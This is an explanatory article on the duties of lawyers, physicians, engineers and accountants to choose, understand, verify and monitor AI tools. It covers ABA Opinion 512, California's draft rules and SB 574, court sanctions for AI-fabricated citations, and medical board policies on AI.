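# The professional duty to choose and understand AI tools in law, medicine, engineering and accountancy

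## What is the duty to choose a tool competently?

Tool-selection competence is the knowledge and judgment a person needs to choose a tool suited to a task, understand its limits and keep reviewing its use. In law, medicine, engineering and accountancy, it is part of a wider duty to work competently, and the bodies that govern those professions have begun to explain how it applies to artificial intelligence (AI). Their guidance covers both AI products built for one profession, such as software that analyses medical scans, and general-purpose tools, which are sold for any kind of work. The professional remains answerable for the result with either kind.

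Choosing an AI tool is harder than choosing a calculator or a law library. A language model can produce a fluent legal memo or a plausible diagnosis that contains a hallucination (output with no basis in fact), such as a citation to a nonexistent case. It can also leave something out, which is much harder to spot.

### What a licence adds

A licence is the state's permission to do work that is unlawful without it. The U.S. Supreme Court gave a classic American account of why states require licences in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). Dent had practised medicine in the state since 1876. In 1882 the state began to require a certificate from its board of health, and the board refused him one because it did not consider his medical college reputable. He kept practising, a jury convicted him, and the court fined him fifty dollars.

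Justice Field, writing for the Supreme Court, upheld the law. He reasoned that anyone may need a physician, but "comparatively few can judge of the qualifications of learning and skill" that a physician has, so patients have to rely on the licence. He also thought it obvious that a state could require physicians to keep up with new knowledge to stay in practice.

He had new remedies in mind, but the reasoning applies fairly directly to software. A patient who cannot assess a physician's training is no better able to assess the diagnostic model the physician consults. Somebody has to judge the model for the patient, and the licence is the patient's only assurance that this person is fit to do so.

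Someone who asks a chatbot about their own tax return mostly risks their own money, but an accountant who does the same with a client's return risks the client's money, and the client is paying for judgment that they cannot easily check. Professional Engineers and Geoscientists Newfoundland and Labrador (PEGNL), which licenses both professions in that Canadian province, makes a similar distinction in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026). The guideline does not cover personal use of AI unless that use affects professional obligations or the public's view of the professions.

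The state can also take a licence away. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the boards that license American physicians, describes medical practice in its *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States* as a privilege granted by the people of a state rather than an inherent right. According to its page *About Physician Discipline*, the milder measures a board can take against a physician who falls short include a reprimand, a fine or compulsory further education. A board can also put a physician on probation, restrict what they may do, or suspend or revoke their licence.

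This power applies only to licence holders. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the FSMB notes that state boards "do not regulate tools or technologies, only the licensed physicians" who use them. A medical board can therefore set requirements about AI only for physicians. It cannot, for example, order a developer to retrain a model.

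### Four parts of the duty

A duty to use AI competently can require four different things. The first is selection, or deciding whether a tool is fit for purpose, meaning suitable for the specific task and setting. The second is understanding roughly how the tool works, what data its developer trained it on and where it tends to fail. The third is verification, or checking a particular output rather than judging the tool as a whole. The fourth is monitoring whether the tool still performs well months after its adoption, when the vendor may have changed it or the cases may have changed.

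A professional can easily do one of these well and another badly. Suppose a lawyer asks an AI research tool for the decisions on a disputed contract term. She reads every case on the list and confirms that the quotations are accurate. But the tool's database leaves out one of the state's appeal courts, so she misses two decisions that go against her client. She verified the results faultlessly but chose the wrong tool for the job.

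More of the same checking would not have helped her, because she could not check a case that was missing from the page. She could have caught the problem by judging the tool, either by finding out what the database covered before she relied on it or by running the same question through a second source.

A professional can also understand a tool and still fail in this duty. An engineer might choose a well-tested program that suits the structure, understand its assumptions, and then sign the drawings without looking at them. Or an accountant might understand a tool but choose it badly, for example by using a chatbot for the latest tax changes because the deadline is tonight, despite knowing that its training data stops before them.

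Monitoring is the easiest of the four to neglect, since nothing prompts it. A physician who carefully reviews each output may still miss a gradual decline in a tool's accuracy, because each error looks ordinary on its own, so someone has to review the errors together. The FSMB holds that clinical systems using AI "must be continually monitored and refined", and presents this as joint work for physicians, health systems, data scientists and regulatory agencies.

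The four tasks need not fall to one person. Hospitals and insurers often select the tools that physicians use, and the FSMB asks them to give physicians training and performance reports on those tools. PEGNL expects engineering firms to keep a list of approved tools. The individual professional then has a narrower choice, but must still decide whether to use the approved tool on the case at hand.

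The Newfoundland and Labrador guideline is unusual in naming selection explicitly. PEGNL defines "AI competency" as the "knowledge, skills, and judgment required to select, validate, deploy, and oversee AI systems" within a member's own discipline, and includes an understanding of their limitations and risks. "Oversee" covers much of what monitoring involves. "Validate" differs slightly from verification because the engineer validates the system, and the guideline has a separate requirement to check individual outputs.

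Most codes have no such definition and cover the choice of tools only through a general duty of competence. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), for instance, summarises its fundamental principle of professional competence and due care as maintaining professional knowledge and skill and acting diligently. The summary doesn't mention tools, but an accountant who relied on plainly unsuitable software would have trouble claiming to have acted diligently. The FSMB takes this approach openly. It says that its AI policy applies well-established considerations to new technology, and that the responsibilities of physicians "remain the same".

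A general duty is useful because it does not go out of date when products change, and it covers tools that nobody had thought of when the code was written. But it gives practitioners little warning of which choices a disciplinary panel will later consider incompetent. Much of the AI guidance that professional bodies now publish is meant to give that warning, and its weight depends on who published it and in what form.

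### Who writes the rules, and which of them bind

A regulator has legal power to license and discipline professionals. A standard-setting body writes model rules or codes for regulators to adopt, but does not license anyone. An organization's name does not reliably show which kind it is. For example, the New York State Bar Association (2026) published a notice explaining that it is a voluntary membership association with no responsibility for licensing or disciplining lawyers, and that complaints should go to the committees of the state's appellate courts.

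The American Bar Association (ABA), a standard-setting body, adopted the *Model Rules of Professional Conduct* through its House of Delegates in 1983. Most American jurisdictions model their ethics rules on them, but they bind a lawyer only in the version that the lawyer's own jurisdiction has adopted. The *Model Rules of Professional Conduct Preface* explains that the ABA's standing committee on ethics issues opinions interpreting the rules. These opinions do not themselves bind lawyers, since they only interpret model rules.

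IESBA does the same for accountants internationally. More than 130 jurisdictions recognise, adopt or use its code, and IESBA notes that enforcement depends on each jurisdiction's legal framework. In 2023, for example, IESBA issued its *Technology-related Revisions to the Code*, with the ethics provisions to take effect in December 2024. South Africa's audit regulator, the Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA), then wrote the changes into its own code. According to IRBA's *Technology communique*, it replaced "professional accountant" with "registered auditor" in the amendments so that the text referred to the people IRBA regulates.

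For practical purposes, the FSMB is a standard-setting body. Its members are regulators, and it writes policy for them, but it has no power over any physician's licence. Its 2024 AI policy is optional guidance for state boards. PEGNL is the only clear regulator among the four. It licenses engineers and geoscientists under a 2008 provincial statute and can discipline them.

Whether a document binds professionals depends on its form as well as its author. Under the State Bar of California's *Purpose and Function of the Rules of Professional Conduct* (2018), the rules bind every lawyer, and a wilful violation is a basis for discipline. The official comments printed beneath the rules are intended only to help lawyers interpret them. Opinions of California ethics committees are not binding, but lawyers "should" consult them and may also consider opinions from other jurisdictions and bar associations.

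Ignoring a document can be risky for a professional even when it isn't binding. Minnesota's State Board of Professional Responsibility, in *The Legal Force and Effect of Opinions Issued by the State Board* (1972), describes its opinions as interpretations that guide lawyers' conduct even though they do not bind the state's Supreme Court. The Minnesota ethics lawyer Aram Desteian (2026), in *Quandaries & Quagmires*, reports that the state's lawyer-discipline office often treats ABA opinions as persuasive. But he cautions that the ABA committee often relies on decisions from particular states, whose rules may differ in wording or interpretation from those that apply to the lawyer reading the opinion.

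Guidelines and practice advisories from a regulator are harder to classify as binding or optional. PEGNL describes its guidelines as advice on what is normally expected of "a reasonable and prudent" engineer or geoscientist, but warns that failure to follow them "could lead to discipline". PEGNL also handles complaints, so an engineer in Newfoundland probably has more reason to worry about departing from its guidelines than a lawyer has about departing from an ABA opinion, even though neither is law.

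### Three routes of accountability

When a professional's use of AI goes wrong, someone may be held responsible in three main ways. A regulator can discipline the professional. The client or patient can sue the professional for negligence. The injured person can also bring a product liability claim against the developer, because makers and sellers can be legally responsible for harm caused by a defective product. Different bodies decide these cases, and they decide different questions, so the outcome of one does not settle the others.

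In a disciplinary case, the question is whether the lawyer with the incomplete database broke a rule of conduct. Under California's rule, a violation can be "wilful" even if she did not intend to break the rule. She does have some protection from hindsight. The rules published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch presuppose that a disciplinary body will judge a lawyer on the circumstances at the time, and will recognise that lawyers often act on uncertain or incomplete evidence. A choice of AI tool that was reasonable on the evidence available in spring should not become misconduct because a critical study of the product came out in autumn.

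To win a negligence claim, a client has to show that the professional fell below the standard of care and that the lapse caused a loss. The standard of care is the level of skill and care that a court expects of a reasonable member of the profession. If the judge found the two missing decisions unaided and ruled for the client, the client would have little loss to claim for, but the regulator could still ask whether the lawyer had been competent.

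American conduct rules deliberately separate these two questions. The State Bar of California specifies that breaking a rule does not by itself give anyone a claim for damages. Under the rules published by the North Dakota Courts, a violation also should not create a presumption that the lawyer breached a legal duty. But both states accept that a violation may be evidence of such a breach. A client's lawyer could therefore cite a disciplinary rule in court as evidence of what competent practice requires, and the court would decide how much weight to give it.

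Medical boards also use malpractice data to look for misconduct. Some open an investigation after a physician has a certain number of settlements, though the settlements do not decide the disciplinary case. The FSMB warns that malpractice claims are not always a reliable measure of a physician's competence, partly because insurers sometimes settle for reasons unrelated to the merits and without consulting the physician.

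Product liability deals mainly with physical injury and damaged property, so it is easier to see in medicine than in law. If an imaging tool misses a tumour because of a software flaw, the patient might sue the developer over the defect and the physician over the decision to rely on the tool, and might also complain to the medical board. Proving one claim would not disprove the other, and a court might find both the developer and the physician responsible.

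PEGNL, which regulates engineers in Newfoundland and Labrador, tells its members that engineering software "cannot be used as a defense" in disciplinary proceedings over their work. It also acknowledges that legal liability is a matter for the courts. An engineer in the province could therefore lose a licence over a flawed AI-assisted design even if a court held the software's developer liable for the same flaw.

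## What must lawyers know about the AI tools they use?

The ABA's Model Rule 1.1 requires lawyers to represent clients competently, with the legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the matter reasonably needs. The rule does not mention technology, but in 2012 the ABA amended Comment 8 to the rule to tell lawyers to keep up with "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". Most states have since adopted some version of the amendment.

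A lawyer can satisfy Comment 8 without knowing much about any particular product. For example, a lawyer who has read that chatbots invent cases has kept up with a risk, but may not know whether their firm's research tool includes unpublished decisions. The ABA's ethics committee addressed this gap in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), its first opinion on generative AI (software that produces new text, images or other content).

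### What Opinion 512 asks for

The committee expects lawyers to have a "reasonable understanding" of what the specific tool they might use can and cannot do, but it does not expect them to become AI experts. It also warns that a tool whose data is narrow, out of date or biased may give unreliable or incomplete answers, and that a language model may combine accurate pieces of information into a false statement or invent something. A lawyer who relied on a database that lacked decisions from one of the state's appeal courts, and never asked what it covered, would probably fall short of this standard even if every case she cited was real.

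Lawyers who lack the knowledge may draw on others who have it. This is sensible, since few lawyers could evaluate a language model alone. But the person who knows most about a legal AI product usually works for the company selling it, and the opinion does not require the adviser to be independent. A lawyer could therefore arguably comply by asking only the sales representative, without learning much about the product.

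Lawyers also have to keep their understanding current. The committee suggests reading about AI tools aimed at lawyers, taking courses and consulting people who know the technology. It doesn't say how often lawyers should update their knowledge or which events, such as a change of model, should prompt them to do so.

Under the opinion, a lawyer must protect confidentiality by finding out, before entering client information into a tool, who could see it and whether the tool will learn from it. The committee tells lawyers to read the terms of use and the privacy policy, or to consult someone who has. If the tool learns from what users enter, the lawyer first needs the client's informed consent, and a standard paragraph in the engagement letter is not enough. Checking a tool in this way is vendor due diligence (checks on a tool's supplier, documentation, disclosed limits and contract terms before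 adoption). Lawyers are better placed to do it than most professionals because much of it is reading contracts.

Lawyers generally have to learn at their own expense. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer may not charge a client for time spent learning a tool the lawyer will use regularly, unless the client asked for that tool. The New York State Bar Association has taken a similar position, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. A large firm can spread the cost of evaluating a product over hundreds of lawyers, but a sole practitioner has to pay all of it.

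### How much checking is enough

Opinion 512 is least precise about verification. A lawyer who relies on AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" may be incompetent, and how much is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. For example, the committee accepts that a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts need not reread every contract. Half a year after the opinion, *Generative AI and the Duty of Competence Conundrum* (Choi and Kalogjera-Sackellares, 2025) still described how much review competence requires as an open question.

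The committee also suggests that a tool built for legal practice may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's experience with it gives good reason to trust it. Yet a footnote in the same opinion cites *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), in which Varun Magesh and colleagues found that leading legal research products also hallucinated. The committee does not explain how it reconciles this finding with its suggestion.

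Midpage, a company that sells an AI legal research platform, makes a reasonable case for the suggestion in its *Public Comment on Proposed Amendments to the California Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026). Many legal tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the tool retrieves real documents from a database and the model writes from them. This makes the model less likely to invent a case and lets the lawyer follow a link from each claim to its source. Midpage has an obvious interest here, but it cites a randomised trial in which work done with such a tool contained fewer hallucinated citations than work done with a model that had no documents to draw on. It also concedes that retrieval does not eliminate fabrication.

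However, retrieval mostly removes invented cases, the error that is easiest to catch. A lawyer who searches for an invented case will usually discover the problem within a minute. Catching a misdescribed real case takes longer because the lawyer has to read the decision, and a link to the source can make the claim look already checked. A legal tool may therefore justify less effort in checking whether a case exists, but not in checking whether it supports the argument.

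Familiarity with a tool is an even weaker reason to trust it. A lawyer who has used a tool two hundred times without finding an error has good evidence that it is reliable only if she looked for errors each time. If she checked lightly because she trusted the tool, her clean record is mostly a result of the light checking.

The opinion is stricter about litigation. Before submitting material to a court, lawyers have to review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including a failure to cite controlling authority. So the suggestion about legal tools does damage mainly in advice, contracts and internal research, where no judge or opponent will look up the cases.

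### California's drafts and its statute

California tried to replace this sliding scale with a fixed duty and then partly retreated. In August 2025 the state's Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider moving the principles of its informal 2023 AI guidance into the official comments on the conduct rules. The court also asked it to consider agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

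The State Bar of California's ethics committee, COPRAC, approved a first draft on March 13, 2026, and the bar published it for comment in *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its central requirement, as quoted by the legal technology blog LawNext (2026), is that a lawyer using technology "must independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. LawNext noted that the draft made no exception for routine or low-stakes tasks.

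California's draft comment, read literally, would have been very hard to follow. It covered all technology, including a program that sorts fifty thousand emails by relevance so that nobody has to read them all. A lawyer who tested a summarising tool on a sample of contracts could have followed the ABA's advice without meeting California's comment.

On June 12, COPRAC approved a second draft, which the State Bar of California published under the same title. The new comment on competence calls for professional judgment about all aspects of a lawyer's use of technology, including inputs and outputs. It keeps a strict duty to verify only for legal authorities. A lawyer who cites a case to a client or another party must check that the case exists and that the citation is accurate, and the separate duty of candour covers citations to a court. "All aspects" is broad enough to include the choice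 of tool, although COPRAC does not mention it explicitly. The March wording left that choice out by concentrating on output.

COPRAC also softened its draft on communication. In March it wanted lawyers to give clients enough information to make an informed decision whenever the use of technology posed a significant risk or materially affected the work. In June it asked them instead to evaluate what they need to tell the client, considering the technology's benefits as well as its risks.

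It raised the confidentiality threshold from a "material" to a "substantial" risk that a system will expose client information to improper use. But it listed what a lawyer should consider in judging that risk, such as how the technology works, whether it retains data or trains on it, what security it has and who else might gain access. A lawyer could use that list to compare two products, but neither draft offers as much help on accuracy.

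The drafts on candour, firm management and the supervision of staff did not change. COPRAC kept a phrase in the candour comment that singled out AI-generated citations, although Midpage had asked it to drop the phrase because lawyers might infer that citations from other sources need less care.

The wording is not final. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists a further round of consultation on the AI amendments, open until January 12, 2027. The final amendments will probably carry less force than some of the coverage suggested. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) explain in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, a memo to the bar's trustees, that COPRAC proposed changing only the rules' comments, which do not themselves bind California lawyers. LawNext, by contrast, described the proposals as making AI duties part of the enforceable rules.

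The revised guidance attached to that memo goes further than either draft on what lawyers must know. Before deploying an AI system, an attorney must reasonably understand its capabilities, data sources, limitations and material risks. The attorney must then review and correct its outputs. The attorney must also reassess the system periodically, because vendors update their models, and when using it for a new kind of legal task. The trustees approved the guidance in May 2026, but it is a resource for lawyers and does not bind them.

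California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), attorneys may not delegate the practice of law to generative AI. They must take "reasonable steps" to verify its output and correct errors, and must tell the court when they have used it for a document they submit. A responsible attorney must have "personally verified" every citation in a court filing.

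The statute thus leaves lawyers room for judgment about ordinary output but almost none about citations. Carolino (2026) reports in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* that the law firm Holland & Knight interprets the citation rule as covering citations from every source, including an associate or an earlier brief. An opponent who wants sanctions for a mistake must first serve the motion and give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing.

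SB 574 restricts the choice of tool only to protect confidentiality. Attorneys may not enter nonpublic information into a system unless access is limited to themselves and to authorised people who must keep it confidential. Holland & Knight thinks this may exclude some consumer products. An attorney who picks a secure but inaccurate research tool breaks none of the new AI provisions so long as they verify its output. Any objection to the choice itself would have to rest on the general duty of competence, which the statute expressly preserves.

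### New York, Florida and tools that act

New York's courts agree with California about checking citations but not about disclosure. The New York Unified Court System (2026) explains that under a new court rule, Part 161, lawyers may use AI to prepare court papers from June 1, 2026 and need not disclose it. They must review each paper carefully and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Individual judges may still set their own AI rules. In October the courts followed the rule with a guide that tells attorneys to document their checks as well as carry them out, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026).

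Part 161 deals with what goes into a filing. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on October 31, do not bind lawyers but cover much more of their work with AI. Guideline 1A deals with competent use of AI tools, and Guideline 1B with bias, reliability and "consequential uses". By placing reliability alongside competence, the association treats it as something a lawyer has to think about in advance.

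Guideline 9D places vendors and automated systems under the same heading as the supervision of nonlawyer staff. The comparison is useful but limited, because a lawyer can instruct a paralegal and ask how they reached an answer, but has little control over a vendor that suddenly changes its model.

The association has a separate guideline for agentic AI, 9E, on "systems authorized to act". Checking output is not enough with these systems, because an agent may already have sent an email by the time the lawyer reads it. The lawyer has to know beforehand what the agent can do. California's revised guidance requires attorneys to understand when an agentic system may act without prompting, what data it can reach and what safeguards would stop an error, and to provide more oversight the more autonomy the system has. *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, in the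 Daily Journal, criticised COPRAC's first draft comments for not mentioning agentic AI even though the Supreme Court had asked for it to be covered. LawNext was less critical and thought that the duties of verification and supervision would cover agents anyway.

*Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reports that a proposed Florida Bar advisory opinion would bar AI agents from taking depositions, negotiating claims or doing other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. The opinion would also have lawyers tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording a conversation.

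In the opinion's main example, a lawyer asks an agent to do a routine task, managing a calendar, and the agent assigns other agents to read the lawyer's emails, transcribe meetings and contact the people invited. Each of those tasks carries its own risks, and a lawyer who thought of the product as a calendar may not have considered any of them. The bar's ethics review committee is due to vote on the proposal in the week of December 7, 2026. If the committee approves it, the board of governors would probably take a final vote in the spring.

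### Do courts punish the choice of tool or the unchecked output?

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in an opening brief were fabricated. The lawyer had drafted the brief himself, asked ChatGPT to improve it, used other AI programs to check the result for errors, and filed it without reading it. He told the court that he had not known such tools invent legal sources. The court fined him $10,000. It refused to award fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not noticed the fabrications either.

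The court sanctioned him for what he filed rather than for his ignorance of the tool. It held that no filing should contain a citation, from AI or any other source, that the responsible attorney has not "personally read and verified". SB 574 adopts nearly the same sentence but omits "read". The omission may make little difference, because a lawyer can hardly confirm that a case supports an argument without reading the case.

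Using products designed for lawyers did not prevent citation errors in *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), an insurance dispute in a federal court in California. One of the plaintiff's lawyers prepared an outline using two such products, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, along with Google Gemini, a general-purpose tool. Colleagues at a second firm used the outline to write a brief without knowing where it came from. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The special master handling the dispute discovered the problem when he looked up authorities that had interested him.

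He struck the brief, denied the relief it sought and ordered the firms to pay about $31,100 towards the other side's costs. He did not attribute the false citations to any one of the three products. Because nobody had checked the citations, the lawyers would have been in the same position whichever product was at fault, and buying a legal product gave them no defence.

In England, the Divisional Court has scrutinised a lawyer who had not chosen the AI tool himself. *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister acting for a homeless man had cited five nonexistent cases, and an earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. She denied using AI, but the court concluded that she had either used it or deliberately included fake citations. In the other, a solicitor in an £89 million claim against Qatar National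 Bank had relied on research his client did with AI, and had cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist.

The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It considered that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings, but decided not to start them. Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave the judgment, wrote that free chatbots such as ChatGPT "are not capable of conducting reliable legal research". Her assessment was of the products of mid-2025 and will become outdated, but the duty she set out applies to every product. Lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before they use it.

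American judges have also accepted the use of reliable AI tools without making it an offence to choose an unreliable one. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the case that first made fabricated citations notorious, Judge Castel wrote that there was nothing "inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool. He fined the lawyers $5,000 for abandoning their responsibilities when they submitted invented judicial opinions and kept standing by those opinions after the court had questioned them.

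In these cases, the courts punished lawyers for filing output they had not checked. A poor choice of tool mostly explained how the false citation got into the filing. The courts focused on the output because a fabricated case is easy to prove, and citing one breaches a duty the lawyer owes directly to the court. A careless choice of software leaves nothing in the record if the lawyer catches its mistakes before filing.

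State discipline seems to be following the same pattern. Mohebbi and Brewer mention three California disciplinary matters that the bar publicised in April 2026, all involving fabricated authorities. In another case over nonexistent citations, a State Bar judge declined to refer the lawyer to an alternative discipline programme and doubted there could be grounds for a referral, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program*.

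The lawyer whose database lacks an appeal court would pass most of these tests. Her citations are real, so she complies with Part 161 and the citation rule in SB 574. The ABA's rule on candour requires her to disclose adverse controlling authority only if she knows of it, and she does not. Only the general duty of competence covers her mistake, and nobody could enforce that duty until someone noticed the missing cases.

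### A regulator that examined the tool first

American state bars mainly license individual lawyers, so they usually learn about a lawyer's AI tool after something has gone wrong. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, also authorises law firms and can ask about a firm's tools before the firm opens. In May 2025 it authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court.

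Before agreeing, the SRA sought reassurance about how the firm would check the system's work, protect confidential information and manage the risk of hallucinations. The system needs the client's approval before it takes a step, and it cannot propose case law, which the SRA considered high-risk for language models. The SRA was deciding whether one product was fit for one kind of work. The firm's named solicitors remain accountable for everything the system produces.

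## What do medical boards expect of physicians who use AI?

American medical boards cannot vet an AI product as the SRA vetted Garfield.Law, so they deal with AI only through the physicians who use it. The Federation of State Medical Boards' (FSMB) 2024 policy describes fairly fully what boards might expect of those physicians. Delegates from the country's 70 state medical and osteopathic boards adopted the policy as optional guidance at their annual meeting, according to an FSMB release (2024).

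The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) advises boards against writing rules for particular uses of AI, because the technology would change faster than boards could update the rules. It wants boards to judge physicians by medicine's existing ethical principles, such as avoiding harm and respecting patients' choices.

### Scrutiny that rises with risk

Under the policy, the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any harm that results. Taken alone, that would include harm that care could not have prevented. The FSMB moderates this by tying a board's scrutiny to risk, which generally rises as a tool's work comes closer to the practice of medicine. According to an article by two health lawyers on JD Supra, the FSMB's diagram of this scale puts administrative tasks at the low end and clinical decision support at the high end, with chatbots and talk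 therapy just below it.

The scale is broadly sensible, but some products are hard to place on it. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note. This looks like clerical work, but a draft that omits a drug allergy could lead the next physician to prescribe that drug. The FSMB therefore expects physicians to review records that AI has helped to write. It also reports that inadequate record-keeping was the basis for 6% of disciplinary actions by state boards from 2015 to 2019. A physician may be more likely to face board action for leaving an AI-drafted note unread than for using an advanced diagnostic model.

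### Reasons for following or rejecting advice

The FSMB expects physicians to know about a tool's design, training data and outputs, so that they can assess its reliability and reduce bias. The ABA asks lawyers for a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and the FSMB goes further by naming the training data. This addition makes sense in medicine because a model that is accurate on average can still perform badly for a particular kind of patient. A physician who knows only the overall accuracy of a skin-cancer model would have no reason to hesitate to use it on a patient whose skin tone was rare in the training images.

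A physician who follows an AI recommendation should also be prepared to explain why. Following it without a rationale "may not be within the standard of care", even if the patient does well. A board could therefore object to how the physician made the decision even when the patient has no loss to sue over.

A physician who rejects an AI tool's recommendation should document the reason and be ready to defend it if the patient does badly. The FSMB adds that the reason should generally be that following the recommendation would not uphold the standard of care. This favors the tool's recommendation over the physician's preference. For example, the tool may recommend one of two acceptable drugs, while the physician prefers the other because the patient dreads the first one's side effects. Prescribing the recommended drug would have met the standard of care, so the physician has made a good decision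 without the kind of reason the FSMB generally expects.

The word "generally" allows for such cases, and a board seems unlikely to discipline anyone over this one. But the policy explicitly calls for a written reason only when the physician departs from the advice. That could encourage automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. The FSMB warns about this over-reliance elsewhere in the policy.

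Once a tool has produced a result, the physician cannot ignore it, and the record must show how the physician used or will use it. This is reasonable for a tool that a physician consults about one patient, but much more demanding for a program that a hospital runs in the background on every patient and that produces dozens of alerts in a shift. The FSMB also considers it a breach of professional duty not to apply human judgment to "any output of AI". The State Bar of California used similarly broad wording in its March 2026 draft and narrowed it three months later. The FSMB has kept its wording, though its risk scale suggests that boards should not spend much time on trivial outputs.

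The policy gives patients a larger role than most legal guidance gives clients. Physicians should get a patient's consent before using an AI tool in the patient's care, disclose when and how they use AI, and explain what the tool can and cannot do. They must also be able to explain the diagnosis and treatment options independently. New York's courts, by contrast, let lawyers prepare filings with AI without disclosing it. Unlike a judge, who can check a citation without knowing how the lawyer found it, a patient has few ways to check a diagnosis.

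### Can a physician interpret a black box?

Some algorithms are too complex for anyone to trace how they reached a recommendation. The FSMB accepts that these "black box" tools may still greatly benefit patients, and it does not want boards to prohibit them outright. A physician who uses one should be able to offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how it arrived at an output, but need not explain every step. The physician should also be able to explain why following or ignoring that output meets the standard of care.

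Physicians can explain a decision they made with the help of AI. Suppose a hospital's model warns that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician can examine the patient, check the blood pressure and latest test results, and decide whether to start antibiotics. She can defend that decision without knowing how the model works.

Interpreting the model is much harder. It may have responded to the hour of the patient's blood test, because clinicians in its training data had mostly ordered tests at three in the morning for patients who already worried them. The physician might reasonably infer from the chart that it had responded to the patient's falling blood pressure. She would then be wrong, and neither she nor the board could easily find out. Asking the tool may not help, since a language model's explanation of its answer is more generated text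 and may not describe what produced the answer.

The problem is worst when a tool can detect what physicians cannot, which is also when it is most useful. If a model detects disease from a pattern in an eye scan that no human can see, the physician has no finding of her own to compare with the output. She could still describe what data the model uses, what its developer trained it to predict, and how often it has been right about patients like hers. This information can be a good reason to rely on the model. Physicians have long prescribed lithium for a similar reason: trials showed that it helped patients, although nobody had established how it works. But a record of success does not explain how the model reached this particular output.

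The FSMB does not define "reasonable interpretation", so a board could accept evidence of this kind, and it probably should. A board that required physicians to explain how a tool works would favour those who are good at making up an explanation, and might discourage others from using well-tested tools. The drawback of accepting this evidence is that physicians would depend on others for performance data.

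### What physicians need from hospitals and developers

The FSMB expects much of this information to come from whoever selected the tool. Hospitals and insurers should give physicians training and performance reports, and should regularly review whether the tools work. Developers should help physicians know when and how to use a product, and should protect the patient data used to build and evaluate it.

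Developers should also design tools that medical boards can audit and understand, so that a board can judge whether a physician who relied on one departed from the standard of care. This is hard to reconcile with accepting black boxes. An audit could show how often a tool makes mistakes, but it might not show whether a physician interpreted a particular output correctly.

Medical boards cannot enforce these requests, so a developer can refuse to describe its training data without breaking any board's rule. A physician who uses the product without that information may still fall short of what the FSMB expects. The information may also become harder to get, because a federal rule of October 2026 ended the requirement to disclose 31 facts about predictive tools in certified health-record software (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026).

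The FSMB describes what follows once a physician "chooses to use AI", but a physician employed by a large hospital may have had no part in the choice and usually can't renegotiate the vendor contract.

### Oregon, New Mexico and Georgia

The Oregon Medical Board (2024) expects its licensees to have "basic AI literacy" regardless of who introduced the AI into the practice, even if a hospital chose it. Licensees must understand the technology and how to use it, explain its capabilities and limits, assess the quality of its output and guard against bias. The board adopted its statement on April 4, 2024, about a month before the FSMB released its policy.

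The Oregon statement is shorter than the FSMB policy and more enthusiastic about AI. The board predicts that clinicians who carefully adopt AI will become more accurate and spend more time with patients than those who don't, and it recommends becoming "tech-fluent" to keep up with a rising standard of care. The statement does not require physicians to know what data a tool was trained on, give reasons for following its advice or tell patients about the tool.

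The New Mexico Medical Board's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (November 8, 2024) combines the two approaches. It reproduces Oregon's paragraph on AI literacy almost word for word and adds the FSMB's expectation that practitioners know a tool's design, training data and outputs. It also requires practitioners to be transparent with patients about AI, but does not mention consent. The policy omits Oregon's predictions about better care, as well as the FSMB's requirement of a rationale and passage on black boxes, although its opening lines acknowledge that some tools are black boxes.

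New Mexico physicians have a demanding duty to know about their AI tools but little guidance on how to justify a decision that relied on one. The board could still ask them to justify such a decision under the ordinary standard of care.

Georgia's House Bill 887, introduced in January 2024, would have prohibited health care decisions based solely on AI. It would also have required "meaningful" review by someone with authority to override the tool, and made the state's medical board adopt AI rules and discipline physicians who broke them, according to *Georgia bill aims to restrict AI in healthcare* in Becker's Hospital Review.

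The JD Supra article reported that Georgia had enacted this bill, but it never became law. LegiScan's *GA HB887* (2024) records that it died in a House committee, and BillTrack50's *GA HB887* (2024) marks it as dead on March 28. The bill therefore never required Georgia's board to write AI rules.

Canada's medical regulators took up the subject earlier. The board of their national federation, FMRAC, approved a summary statement on AI in June 2022, according to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and the Practice of Medicine* (2022). OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later, so the statement predates the general-purpose chatbots that physicians can now use on their own phones. Like the FSMB, the federation represents the regulators and leaves licensing to them.

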